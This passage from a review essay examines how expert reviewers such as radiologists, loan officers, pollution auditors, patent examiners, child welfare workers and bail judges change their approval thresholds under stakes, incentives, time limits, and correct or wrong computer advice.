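| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, laboratory | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |

In both studies, radiologists had a lower threshold for recalling a woman in the laboratory than at work. Laboratory readers caught more cancers and recalled more healthy women, although the rise in false alarms in the American study could be chance. The results for d′, which measures how well radiologists tell cancers from healthy breasts, differ between the studies. The American radiologists appear to have done better in the laboratory, but with only 50 cancers that difference could also be chance. In Sweden, the original radiologists did much better than the study radiologists,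 perhaps because only the original radiologists knew about symptoms and previous biopsies, or because the two groups were different people.

Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the extra misses at work, because radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed that a patient needed them. This is a good argument against the idea that they weren't trying, but it doesn't rule out an effect of stakes on their threshold for recall. A needless recall at work frightens a healthy woman and uses up appointments. Without those consequences, readers in the laboratory should recall more women and miss fewer cancers, as they did.

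The radiologists also adjusted to the share of cancers far less than the formula for the best threshold requires. If the harm from each kind of error stays the same, raising the share from 1% to 50% should reduce the likelihood ratio needed for a recall to about a hundredth of its former value. The rates in the table imply that the American radiologists only halved theirs. They may not have realised how common the cancers had become, or they may have kept to habits formed over years of clinical work.

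Caruso and colleagues found that rarity shifts the threshold more when people learn after each picture whether they were right, as they do in many experiments. Lyu and colleagues found that rarity had no significant effect on novices or experts who identified cancerous blood cells without such feedback. Radiologists seldom get this feedback either, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect of rarity on them. That makes it more likely that something else, such as interruptions or the consequences of needless recalls, caused some of the misses in the clinic.

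### A limit on recalls

Screening programmes often set targets for how many women their radiologists recall. Australia's guidelines suggest recalling no more than about 10% of women at their first screening and 5% at later ones. Such targets give radiologists a reason, unrelated to the individual patient, to avoid false alarms.

In a laboratory study, *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, Mohd Norsuddin, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2019) limited how many women five experienced radiologists could recall. Each read the same 200 examinations three times, at least two months apart. They could recall as many women as they liked the first time, no more than 30 the second time, and no more than 20 the third. The software kept a running count, and readers could change earlier decisions to stay within the limit. The table gives results for the median radiologist.

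| Limit on recalls | Cancers caught, of 20 | Healthy women recalled, of 180 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 34 | 1.7 |
| 30 women (15%) | 13 | 14 | 1.8 |
| 20 women (10%) | 11 | 9 | 1.8 |

Under the limits, the radiologists missed five more cancers and recalled 25 fewer healthy women. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues describe this as reduced performance, and they also report a fall in a standard measure of discrimination. But readers gave detailed confidence scores only to the cases they recalled, so allowing fewer recalls would tend to lower that measure even if they saw the images equally well. The nearly constant d′ indicates that the radiologists were no worse at recognising cancer. They missed more cancers because the limits kept them from recalling some women they would otherwise have recalled, including some who had cancer.

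A penalty for delay had the same effect on Anna. An organisation's target for refusals or returned work can therefore lead experts to approve flaws they have noticed.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to real targets. The limits always became tighter, so fatigue or growing familiarity with the task could have contributed to the changes. The test set also contained so many cancers that, under the strictest limit, even a perfect reader would have needed every allowed recall for a cancer. Among 1,000 women at an ordinary screening, the same 10% limit allows 100 recalls for about seven cancers. Dutch researchers cited by Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues estimated that raising the recall rate above 5% would find relatively few additional cancers. The same percentage limit is therefore likely to reduce cancer detection less in practice than in the experiment.

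With no limit, the five radiologists recalled between 18.5% and 34% of the women. Mohd Norsuddin and colleagues suggest that the radiologists recalled so many partly because they knew no patient would be affected. Without patients or recall targets, each reader can settle on a personal threshold, which may explain both this wide range and why the nine radiologists in the 2008 study differed more in the laboratory than in the clinic.

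### Three million decisions about real patients

If high stakes keep a radiologist's standards steady, those standards should not depend on how many images the radiologist has already read that day. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) examines 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in Norway's screening programme. Two radiologists read each examination independently, and if either found it suspicious, they discussed whether to recall the woman. The researchers treated readings as one batch until the radiologist paused for at least 15 minutes.

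Radiologists flagged an estimated 88.6% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch, 85.9% at the 150th and 82.4% at the 300th, after adjustment for the time of day, the weekday and differences between radiologists. The share of healthy women flagged also fell, from 5.2% to 4.1% and then 3.2%. These rates imply a d′ of about 2.8 at all three positions. As batches went on, radiologists seem to have required more evidence before flagging an image, rather than becoming worse at reading it.

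The radiologists also became faster, with the median reading time falling from 35 seconds at the tenth position to 23 seconds at the 150th. This change in speed accounted for only about a sixth of the link between position and correctly flagged cancers. Tiredness may explain some of the rest. Backmann and colleagues also suggest that a long run of healthy images leads radiologists to expect the next one to be healthy. This explanation fits a change in threshold better than tiredness does.

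An important weakness of these estimates is that radiologists may have read some suspicious cases first. The first three images in a batch contained nearly twice as many correctly flagged cancers as those after the 66th, and the researchers suspect that colleagues had sometimes pointed out suspicious cases. They left the first three positions out of the adjusted estimates, but reading suspicious cases first would still have removed obvious cancers from the rest of the batch. The figures also count a cancer as missed only if the other radiologist flagged it, so they overstate the share of cancers caught. Radiologists were also not randomly assigned to long or short batches. In a randomised trial that Backmann and colleagues cite, changing the order of images for the second reader made no difference to cancer detection, but half the batches in that trial contained 35 examinations or fewer.

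Even with these doubts, the Norwegian records are evidence against the idea that a serious enough purpose keeps a reviewer's standards fixed. The danger to a woman with cancer was the same whether the radiologist saw her images tenth or 150th. A change of 2.7 percentage points is small for one radiologist, and the second reader will catch some of the cancers the first misses. But a national programme makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year.

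### Wrong advice from AI

Laboratory experiments in which radiologists receive wrong advice from a machine have produced much larger effects. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. The radiologists had to place each mammogram in a standard category of suspicion. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

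The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

| Radiologists | Correct category when the advice was right | Correct category when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time. Some of those errors would have mattered less in a clinic, because two neighbouring categories can lead to the same treatment. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested that making users feel accountable could reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this.

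Wrong advice can also cause false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for bulges in blood vessels. When software wrongly marked a bulge, inexperienced readers called 23% of scans unremarkable, compared with 63% without the marks. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable either way. Each group contributed only 30 readings, so the difference between them is uncertain.

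Six weeks after their first session, the radiologists in the Swedish laboratory study read the 758 examinations again, this time with advice from a real commercial AI system. They caught 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, and recalled 14% of the healthy women, down from 33%. Their d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75. The advice, or practice from the first session, seems to have helped them tell cancers from healthy breasts, but they also became more reluctant to recall anyone. Their average time per examination fell from 21 seconds to 13.

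The radiologists improved overall but made some serious errors. With the AI, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but they overlooked 39 they had previously caught. They were more likely to abandon a correct suspicion when the signs were subtle than when they were striking. Still, they weren't simply copying the AI, and they caught 284 cancers in the second session while the AI alone flagged 261.

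Results from actual screening look more encouraging. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the other group, two radiologists read every examination. According to The ASCO Post, the AI also highlighted suspicious areas, and an earlier analysis found that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

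The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which grew too late to be seen at screening. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cancers in groups of about 53,000 women each. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers could conclude that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Screening also caught a significantly larger share of cancers in the AI group than in the other group, where it caught 73.8%. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women avoided a false alarm, according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

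This does not show that radiologists resist wrong advice when real patients depend on them. MASAI compared two complete ways of running screening, and the AI changed how many radiologists read an examination as well as what they saw. A programme can improve even if its radiologists follow every mistake the AI makes. Suppose radiologists working without AI would catch 74 of 100 cancers and an AI system would correctly flag 80. Radiologists who simply copied it would catch six more cancers while accepting all 20 of its misses.

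The laboratory results and the trial are also compatible because an AI system's advice to clear a woman is nearly always right in screening, where nearly all the women are healthy. In the experiment with simulated advice, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Radiologists could be misled just as easily in both settings and still do far less harm in screening. They could also be more easily misled at work, since long experience of correct advice gives them little reason to question the next suggestion. It isn't possible to tell from overall cancer rates which is true.

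England has begun a larger trial. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will cost £10 million and include nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment is under way. Even in a trial this large, comparing the cancers found with and without AI won't show how radiologists respond to its errors. Researchers would also need to know which advice was wrong and what the radiologist would have decided without it.

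Evans and colleagues' method could supply both. A hospital could slip old examinations into normal work, including some that showed cancers the AI had scored as low risk and some of healthy women it had flagged. The hospital could randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's advice or have it withheld. The difference between the two groups' decisions would measure how wrong advice affects radiologists who believe that a patient's health depends on their decision.

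## Field trials and natural experiments on working reviewers

The mammogram studies compared radiologists at work with radiologists in a test, but none changed what a radiologist stood to gain or lose. Researchers have made that kind of change with bank loan officers, pollution auditors and journal reviewers. The American patent office does something similar whenever it promotes an examiner, because a promotion cuts the time allowed for each application. In each case the researchers had some way of telling which approvals were mistakes, though some methods were much better than others.

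### Charging loan officers for bad loans

In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) recruited about 200 loan officers from Indian banks to assess real loan applications. The median officer was 35 and had ten years' experience. The applicants were small businesses that wanted to borrow $3,000 to $10,000 without collateral. A large lender had already decided on the applications, so the researchers knew which borrowers had later fallen at least 60 days behind on their payments. The officers saw only what the lender had known at the time.

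The task was close to the officers' ordinary work. Sales agents collect the information for loans of this kind, and the officer who approves them never meets the borrower. In each session of about an hour, an officer read six files. Four of the borrowers had repaid, one had defaulted, and the lender had turned one down. Officers had described a similar mix in their own jobs.

The researchers randomly varied how they paid the officers from session to session. Under the baseline scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving a loan that the borrower repaid, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for refusing a loan. A penalty scheme paid 50 rupees for approving a loan that was repaid, deducted 100 rupees for approving one that defaulted, and paid nothing for a refusal. A commission scheme paid 20 rupees for every approval, whether or not the loan was repaid, and nothing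 for a refusal. For comparison, the median officer earned about 125 rupees an hour.

The penalty scheme changed two things that are separate in the theory of approval thresholds. It made both errors more expensive, which should encourage officers to read more. It also made a bad approval cost twice as much as a wrongful refusal, whereas the two cost the same under the baseline scheme. An officer who cared only about the money should have refused any loan with more than a one in three chance of default, compared with one in two under the baseline.

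The table shows the results when the researchers paid immediately. The d′ column is calculated from the two columns before it, using the same bell-curve assumption as in Anna's case.

| Pay scheme | Bad loans refused | Good loans refused | d′ | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28% | 22% | 0.2 | 64% |
| Penalty for bad loans | 39% | 25% | 0.4 | 64% |
| Commission on every approval | 19% | 13% | 0.2 | 65% |

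The commission mostly lowered the threshold for approval. Officers approved more good loans and more bad ones, and were no better or worse at telling them apart. The penalty seems to have improved their judgment a little, since they refused many more bad loans and only a few more good ones. But when Cole and colleagues compared the same officers and the same loans under different schemes, the 11-point improvement on bad loans shrank to 6 points, which could be due to chance.

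Even with the penalty, these experienced loan officers approved about six in ten of the loans that went bad. The share of correct decisions (which counts refusing a loan that the lender had turned down as correct) hardly varied between pay schemes. A bank that tracked only that share would have concluded that pay made no difference. An officer who approved every file unread would have been right on four out of six, or 67%, which is better than the officers did under any scheme.

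The penalty still raised the bank's profit on each approved loan by an estimated $149 to $176, or 2% to 3% of the median loan. The gain per application examined was smaller and less certain. The commission raised approvals by about eight percentage points without a clear overall effect on profit per loan. Because these loans charged 15% to 30% interest a year, a bank could afford a good many defaults, but an organisation that approves bridges has no such margin.

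Officers facing the penalty also opened about 0.4 more sections of each file than under the baseline scheme, where the average was about five. In some sessions, officers had to buy most sections at 3 rupees each from an allowance, and they kept whatever they didn't spend. They spent an average of 3.2 rupees per file under the penalty scheme and 2.0 under the baseline. (The paper also describes this difference of 1.2 as a number of sections, which would make it three times as large.) Effort varied more between officers than between pay schemes. An officer in the top quarter for effort opened at least 45% more sections than one in the bottom quarter, so a bank might gain more from choosing careful reviewers than from changing how it pays careless ones.

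Officers on commission lost 20 rupees every time they refused a loan, yet they refused 16% of the files. They also didn't read significantly less than officers on the baseline scheme. Cole and colleagues think professional reputation kept them honest, and point out that older officers, who have fewer working years left, opened fewer sections. That is weak support, because older officers may simply need to read less. It does show that people bring their working habits into an experiment, so a payment scheme is rarely the only influence on their behaviour.

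### Losses and delays

In most of the penalty sessions, officers could lose their winnings through bad approvals but could not end up worse off than when they arrived. The researchers removed this protection in some sessions by giving officers 200 rupees at the start, all of which they would lose if they got every decision wrong. This is one of the few tests of whether professionals review more carefully when they can lose money they already hold. The officers read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance, and the bank's profits barely improved. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that losing 200 rupees is much less frightening than losing a job.

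Delaying payment made a clearer difference. In some sessions, officers waited 90 days for the money they had earned. With immediate payment, the penalty scheme led officers to open about a third of a section more per file than the baseline did, but this extra effort disappeared when payment was delayed. Estimated profit per approved loan was also about $100 lower with the delay, though this difference could be due to chance.

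Three months is a short wait by the standards of most approval work. Over 90% of the defaults on these loans happen within five months, while a flaw in a building may take decades to appear. If a 90-day delay can cancel the effect of a strong incentive, the prospect of blame for a distant failure may do little to make a reviewer careful today. The comparison is imperfect, because the delayed bonus was small and a disaster can end a career. Still, it is a reason to give reviewers prompt feedback through checks rather than rely on eventual consequences alone.

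### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The loan officers worked for the side that would lose money on a bad approval. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied auditors who work for the companies they review. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to choose and pay a private firm to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator each year.

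The regulator could withdraw the certification of an audit firm that filed a false report, but hardly anyone checked the reports, and an auditor with a reputation for strictness would have struggled to find customers. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

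The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges visited the plants unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
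- In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This showed how inaccurate each group's reports were. The percentages below are approximate and combine several air and water pollutants.

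| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% |

The gap between the shares of readings that auditors and engineers passed fell from about 29 percentage points to 5. Because this compares overall shares, a reading that an auditor wrongly failed would cancel out one that an auditor wrongly passed, so the gap doesn't measure misses and false alarms separately. But even under the reform, auditors passed slightly more readings than engineers did, which shows that they didn't protect themselves by failing everyone.

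The readings for soot and dust suggest that auditors under the old system were inventing numbers. The auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of plants. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit. An invented reading just under the limit keeps the client out of trouble without looking suspiciously low.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant that had hired it directly, so the reform didn't work only by attracting better auditors. Like the students in Skitka's flight task, who could already read a gauge, the firms already knew how to measure pollution. Their incentives determined whether they did so and reported what they found.

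More accurate reports also led plants to pollute less. Average emissions fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation, mainly because the worst polluters released less into the water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator seldom shut down or disconnected plants that were slightly over the limit, but it did so or threatened to in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report.

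### Which part of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all the parts at once. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail on their own. An auditor who only received a higher fee could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. One who faced rechecks but still depended on plants for work would have a reason to stay lenient. Random assignment without a higher fee would have left auditors too poorly paid to take the readings.

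The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as the accuracy bonus began. Reports from the other plants showed no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate even though they already faced rechecks and no longer depended on the plants for their fees. But the researchers introduced the bonus at all the reformed plants at once, so something else that changed for those plants that year could have caused the jump.

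Weaker evidence suggests that the rechecks also mattered. When the engineers began visiting plants under the old system, auditors whose readings had recently been rechecked became more accurate at such plants, apparently because they realised that this work might now be checked too. No similar evidence separates the effects of random assignment and central payment, since both applied throughout. A regulator who copied only the cheapest part of the reform therefore couldn't know whether it would work.

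### Signing a journal review

Scientific journal reviewers don't depend on the author for a fee, and they seldom earn anything for finding a mistake. Putting their names on their reports is one way to give them more to lose. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) tested this in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, with 420 reviewers from a general medical journal's database. They added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it out for review.

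The researchers randomly decided whether each reviewer had to sign and whether the paper showed its authors' names. On average, reviewers commented on only two of the eight weaknesses. Those who signed found slightly fewer weaknesses (1.7 when the authors' names were hidden and 1.8 when they were visible) than those who didn't (2.1 and 1.9), but none of these differences was statistically significant.

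One group of reviewers received the paper in the journal's usual way and didn't know about the study. They missed about three quarters of the weaknesses even though they thought an author was waiting for a real decision, and their performance did not differ significantly from that of the other reviewers. This suggests that the others did not miss weaknesses merely because they knew the paper was part of an experiment, which is useful evidence about laboratory studies in general.

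Only 221 of the 420 reviewers sent back a report. If people who disliked signing were more likely to drop out, the remaining signers may have been unusually confident or conscientious, and the trial doesn't show how the others would have performed. All the reviewers received the same flawed paper, so Godlee and colleagues could count the errors that reviewers missed but couldn't measure how often signing might lead someone to condemn sound work.

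Hiding the authors' names, by contrast, roughly halved the odds that reviewers recommended rejection, although they found about as many weaknesses as reviewers who saw the names. This looks like a change in the approval threshold with no change in sensitivity. However, the estimate is imprecise and just compatible with no effect.

Other trials gave similar results. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues tested hiding authors' identities and revealing reviewers' identities to a fellow reviewer. Neither made enough difference to the quality of the reviews, the recommendations or the time reviewers took to matter to an editor. Godlee later counted five trials of open review, four of which had found no difference in quality. She argued for signing because it apparently did no harm and she thought authors deserved to know who had judged them. This argument from fairness gives no reason to expect signed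 reviews to catch more errors.

This result is consistent with the experiments in which accountability helped, because signing a review creates a different kind of accountability. Students in the flight task had to answer for their accuracy, whereas a signature exposes a journal reviewer mainly to the author, who may resent unfair criticism but has no reason to complain about a weakness the reviewer missed. A flat fee for each report would have a similar limitation, because reviewers would earn it whether or not they found anything.

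Some reviewers may also have lacked the knowledge to spot the weaknesses. In that case even a well-designed penalty would have had little effect.

### Less time for each patent

Patent examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office decide whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. The law presumes that it is, so an examiner who can't find and explain a reason to refuse must grant the patent. Running out of time therefore favours approval. Approvals also take much less time to write than refusals.

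The Office sets how many hours an examiner should spend on each application. The allowance depends on the technology and shrinks by roughly 10% to 15% with each promotion, presumably because senior examiners should be faster. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used these promotions as a natural experiment. They compared the grant rates of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotion, across more than a million decisions. Supervisors generally assign applications within a technical group at random, so promoted examiners should not have received better inventions.

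The table gives the hours allowed in a complex field, artificial intelligence, and a simple one, compound tools. The last two columns show how many percentage points higher an examiner's grant rate was than at grade 7, before and after adjusting for years of experience.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate | Rise, adjusted for experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
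| 7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| 9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| 13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| 13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| 14, may sign all decisions alone | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

As the time allowance falls by about half, the grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points, a large change given that the Office granted 68% of all applications in the study. Frakes and Wasserman also found that examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to refuse applications for obviousness. Such refusals take especially long to prepare because the examiner may have to combine several earlier documents.

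Promotion changes other things besides time. Until an examiner reaches the second level of grade 13, a senior colleague must review every decision. After that, examiners may sign their first response to an applicant alone, and at grade 14 they may sign everything. The loss of this check might explain some of the later increase in grants, but it can't explain the increase up to the first level of grade 13, which made up most of the total rise and happened when review was still compulsory. Frakes and Wasserman found no change in bonuses or overtime that would have given promoted examiners a financial reason to approve more.

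However, the Office didn't promote examiners at random. Examiners may have been stricter while they were trying to impress their superiors, or changed in other ways as they rose. Comparing each examiner's decisions with their own earlier ones controls for permanent differences between examiners, but not for these changes.

### Were the extra patents mistakes

Nobody had a list of which applications deserved a patent, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventors who had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar rules but spend more on each application. Inventions that an American examiner approved after one of these promotions were less likely to win patents abroad. This suggests that the extra approvals were of lower quality than the rest.

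The foreign decisions are only a rough guide to which patents were mistakes. Both foreign offices approved just 44% of the American patents whose owners had applied to all three, and the rest were probably not all errors. The foreign decisions cannot show whether examiners became less sensitive to problems or more willing to approve. Examiners with a more lenient threshold would also grant weaker patents, because the extra approvals would come from the cases they had found most doubtful. The reduction in searching is better evidence that they were detecting fewer problems.

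Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling examination time would reduce the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). This is consistent with their results before the adjustment for experience. The estimate is also based on the assumption that giving examiners more time reverses the effect of taking time away. An examiner who has approved applications quickly for ten years may not go back to searching like a beginner when given more time.

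Still, the study is the strongest evidence so far that a lack of time can limit an expert's review. The Nairobi students had time left over, and the loan officers could have read more of their files. Many patent examiners say they have no such spare time. A 2010 report commissioned by the Office quotes a junior examiner who felt unable to do what was right because "I'm essentially fighting for my life." Threatening such an examiner with blame for bad patents would not give them more time to review applications.

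### Who pays and who complains

The Office has a financial reason to approve. Wasserman told a Senate committee that examination fees cover less than half of the cost of examinations. The Office makes up much of the difference from fees it collects only when it grants a patent. Unlike a Gujarat auditor who wants the same client next year, an individual examiner doesn't earn more by approving. But an organisation can pass its financial pressure on to its reviewers without paying them for approvals, for example through a quota that leaves little time to build a case for refusal.

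People who want an approval complain when they are refused, but not when the reviewer misses a flaw. An inventor can appeal against a refusal, and a polluting plant could hire a different auditor after a bad report. At banks, wrongful approvals are more visible, because a default is easy to see while a good borrower who was refused goes elsewhere. Where nobody rechecks their work, reviewers have most reason to avoid whichever error brings complaints. The engineers who rechecked audits in Gujarat helped by finding errors that no client would have reported.

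Rechecking costs money, and so does giving reviewers enough time. The Gujarat reform funded both, nearly doubling the usual fee and sending engineers to recheck reviewers' work. By contrast, as patent examiners are promoted, the Patent Office gives them less time per application and eventually stops requiring a colleague to review their decisions. In a 2017 policy proposal, Frakes and Wasserman recommended more examination time, fees that depend less on granting patents, and a limit on how often an applicant can try again with the same invention. These changes would address the Office's finances and examiners' workload, but would not by themselves show senior examiners which approvals had been mistakes.

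Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They caution that the figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of what the plants spent on reducing pollution. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers who repeated the readings might have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

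## Official decisions under review: child welfare, bail and tennis

The loan officers, auditors and patent examiners made their decisions without a computer's assessment, but many officials now have one. Child welfare workers in and around Pittsburgh see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a family. Bail judges in Kentucky hear a defendant's risk level before deciding on the terms of release. Tennis officials make a call first, and a camera system sometimes overturns it in front of the crowd. Researchers have used a software fault, a new law and the gradual spread of the cameras to study how these officials respond to computer errors, recommendations and checks.

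### Wrong scores on a child welfare hotline

Workers on the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send each case for investigation or close it. Closing a case is a kind of approval, so a miss is closing a case in which a child is in danger, and a false alarm is investigating a family that needs no help.

In August 2016 the county gave the workers a tool that estimates risk from public records, including welfare, criminal justice and health records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied how the workers used it. For each child, the tool estimates the probability that the county will remove the child from home and the probability that someone will call about the child again. It converts both into scores from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score for any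 child in the case. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

A fault in the software made some database searches return zeros in place of the real figures, so workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the score that the tool should have displayed and compared it with what the workers saw and did. Their data cover 11,802 cases in which the workers had a real choice. (The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score.)

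Workers closed 34% of all cases with the mandatory label and 43% of those that had it only because of a wrong score. The 34% includes these wrongly labelled cases, so workers must have overridden correct labels less than 34% of the time. They still investigated 57% of the wrongly labelled cases, but this isn't necessarily automation bias, because many of those cases may have belonged just below the cut-off, where an investigation could still be reasonable.

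The workers also seemed to notice risks that the displayed score understated. They investigated almost 60% of cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases in that range. The results gave some support to these choices, as the county later provided services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

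### How the workers could disagree with the score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well largely because they had other evidence. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information about a family's history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who started after August 2016 might never have practised reading the records without a score.

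The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. An explanation might have helped workers notice the fault, for example by showing zero past investigations for a family with a long record. But it might also have looked like a complete summary and discouraged them from opening the records.

A worker could have made all the right choices without suspecting that a score was wrong, because someone who read the records and paid little attention to the score would have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But the workers didn't ignore the tool entirely. The share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45% after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many as it can. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

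Most of the wrong scores in the study were close to the right ones, so it provides little evidence of how workers would respond to a wildly wrong score. The errors also weren't random, because replacing a real figure with zero changes a score only when the family has something on record. A worker who saw a long history might have investigated regardless of the score.

The recalculated scores may also include information that the workers didn't have, because the county sometimes updated its records as a case developed, for instance by naming a different person as the suspected abuser. If investigations led to such updates, a recalculated score could match a worker's decision to investigate partly because it reflected what the investigation found. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the fault did.

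One of their results is hard to explain without such a problem. Among cases that deserved the mandatory label, workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low. Yet workers had begun investigating such cases more often as soon as the tool arrived. It is unclear why introducing the tool changed their decisions in these cases if the displayed score made no difference. Perhaps having a score prompted workers to read the records more carefully, but the study can't confirm this.

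De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that hotline workers might treat a hypothetical call in a laboratory differently from a real report of abuse. They had no laboratory comparison, so they couldn't test whether the stakes for the children made the workers more careful. Their results are still evidence that people in serious jobs don't always follow the machine. Workers had to ask a supervisor before closing a labelled case, which gave them a reason to accept the label, yet they closed a third of those cases. They may have wanted to close more, but De-Arteaga and colleagues don't report how many requests the supervisors refused.

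### A recommendation without new information

The hotline tool gave its users a score and, in the most serious cases, an instruction. When an agency introduces both at once, researchers can't easily tell which one changes decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. It had used some form of risk score for defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, but it didn't attach recommendations to the scores until 2011. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used the 2011 change to study about 131,000 bail decisions.

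Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court employee phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge then takes a few minutes to decide whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail. Releasing the defendant without requiring money counts as approval. A judge approves too readily when a defendant released this way then commits a crime or fails to appear in court.

The employee calculates a risk score by adding points for facts such as earlier missed court dates. During the study, 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the number of points. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, about 90% of defendants. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight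 risk".

The law didn't change how employees calculated the scores, so a judge who knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about that person from the recommendation. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, their decisions should have stayed the same.

Bail decisions changed immediately after the law took effect. Before then, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that this share rose by 15 percentage points compared with high-risk defendants, whose treatment hardly changed. The share rose by 10 to 20 points at every risk score from 0 to 13, which looks like a change in threshold rather than in sensitivity.

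But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the increase could have come from judges who were learning the risk level for the first time. To separate the two effects, Albright compared defendants whose scores were just below and just above each boundary between levels. The table shows how much more often judges released defendants just below a boundary without requiring money bail than those just above it.

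| Boundary | Difference across the boundary | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
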